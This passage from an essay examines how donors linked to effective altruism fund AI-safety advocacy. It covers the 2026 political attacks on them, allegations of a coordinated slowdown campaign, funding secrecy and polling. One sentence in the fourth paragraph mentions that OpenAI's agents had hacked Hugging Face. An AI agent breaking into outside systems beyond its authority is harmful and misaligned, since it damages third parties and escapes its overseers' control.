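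Another reply is that future people have no vote, so elected politicians have little reason to protect people who will be born in 2150, while a foundation is free to do so. Reich uses this as a second defence, according to CSIP Ashoka's *Just Giving*, a review of his book. But future people did not choose the donors either. One donor might fund faster AI development because she thinks it will make our descendants rich, while another funds a campaign to pause it because he thinks it will kill them. Both can sincerely claim to act for future generations, and we can't ask those generations which donor they agree with.

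### The fight over AI policy

Criticism of these donors, mostly those linked with effective altruism, grew sharply in 2026 as heads of AI companies called for slower development and Congress began to consider new laws. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families". David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, said groups tied to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher rules.

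ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reports a similar attack by Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir. He compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism because, in his view, both lead a small enlightened group to restrict everybody else for their own good. Apart from the comparison, his objection is close to Saunders-Hastings's worry about paternalism. Sankar also has an interest in the outcome, since Palantir sells AI software.

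The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges that a network of donors, charities and researchers planned a campaign for a government-ordered slowdown. It cites an open letter that 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed in July 2026. Two non-profits helped organise the letter, and one of them, Encode AI, receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. These links show that donors pay for advocacy, but not that they dictated the signatories' views. OpenAI's agents had just hacked Hugging Face, so the employees also had a real event to react to.

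Complaints about secrecy are more convincing. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* describes a group called Irreplaceable that pays organisers $2,000 a week and planned student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. The group's website names no donors, so students can't use it to find out who is paying for the walkouts. The news site Transformer is more open, disclosing in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Readers can take this into account, but the largest donor to AI safety is still paying for some of the journalism about the field.

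The criticism that followed Anthropic's share offering was more personal. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that effective altruists believe they know better than everyone else where their money should go. The philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, argues that people who judge actions by their overall benefit can often persuade themselves that a selfish choice is good for everyone. Both criticisms apply to all rich donors, but they matter more when the cause is the survival of people who had no say.

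The published replies have come mostly from the movement's organisations, not from its largest funders. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are strange enough that people can sincerely misinterpret them, and that it could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader. The lack of a leader makes a coordinated plot less likely, but it also leaves the public with nobody to hold responsible. Coefficient Giving has at least asked other funders to join it, which would reduce its control.

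The donors may also be closer to public opinion than the White House is. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi reproduces polls in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, and 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He shares these worries but doubts that opinion has changed as much as it seems to have. Voters ranked AI only 22nd out of 39 issues in importance.

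Even if most people agree with the donors, the donors did not need that agreement to start the campaign and could keep paying for it if public opinion changed. But a campaign for a law still has to persuade elected politicians, whereas a foundation can publish a dangerous genome without persuading anyone.
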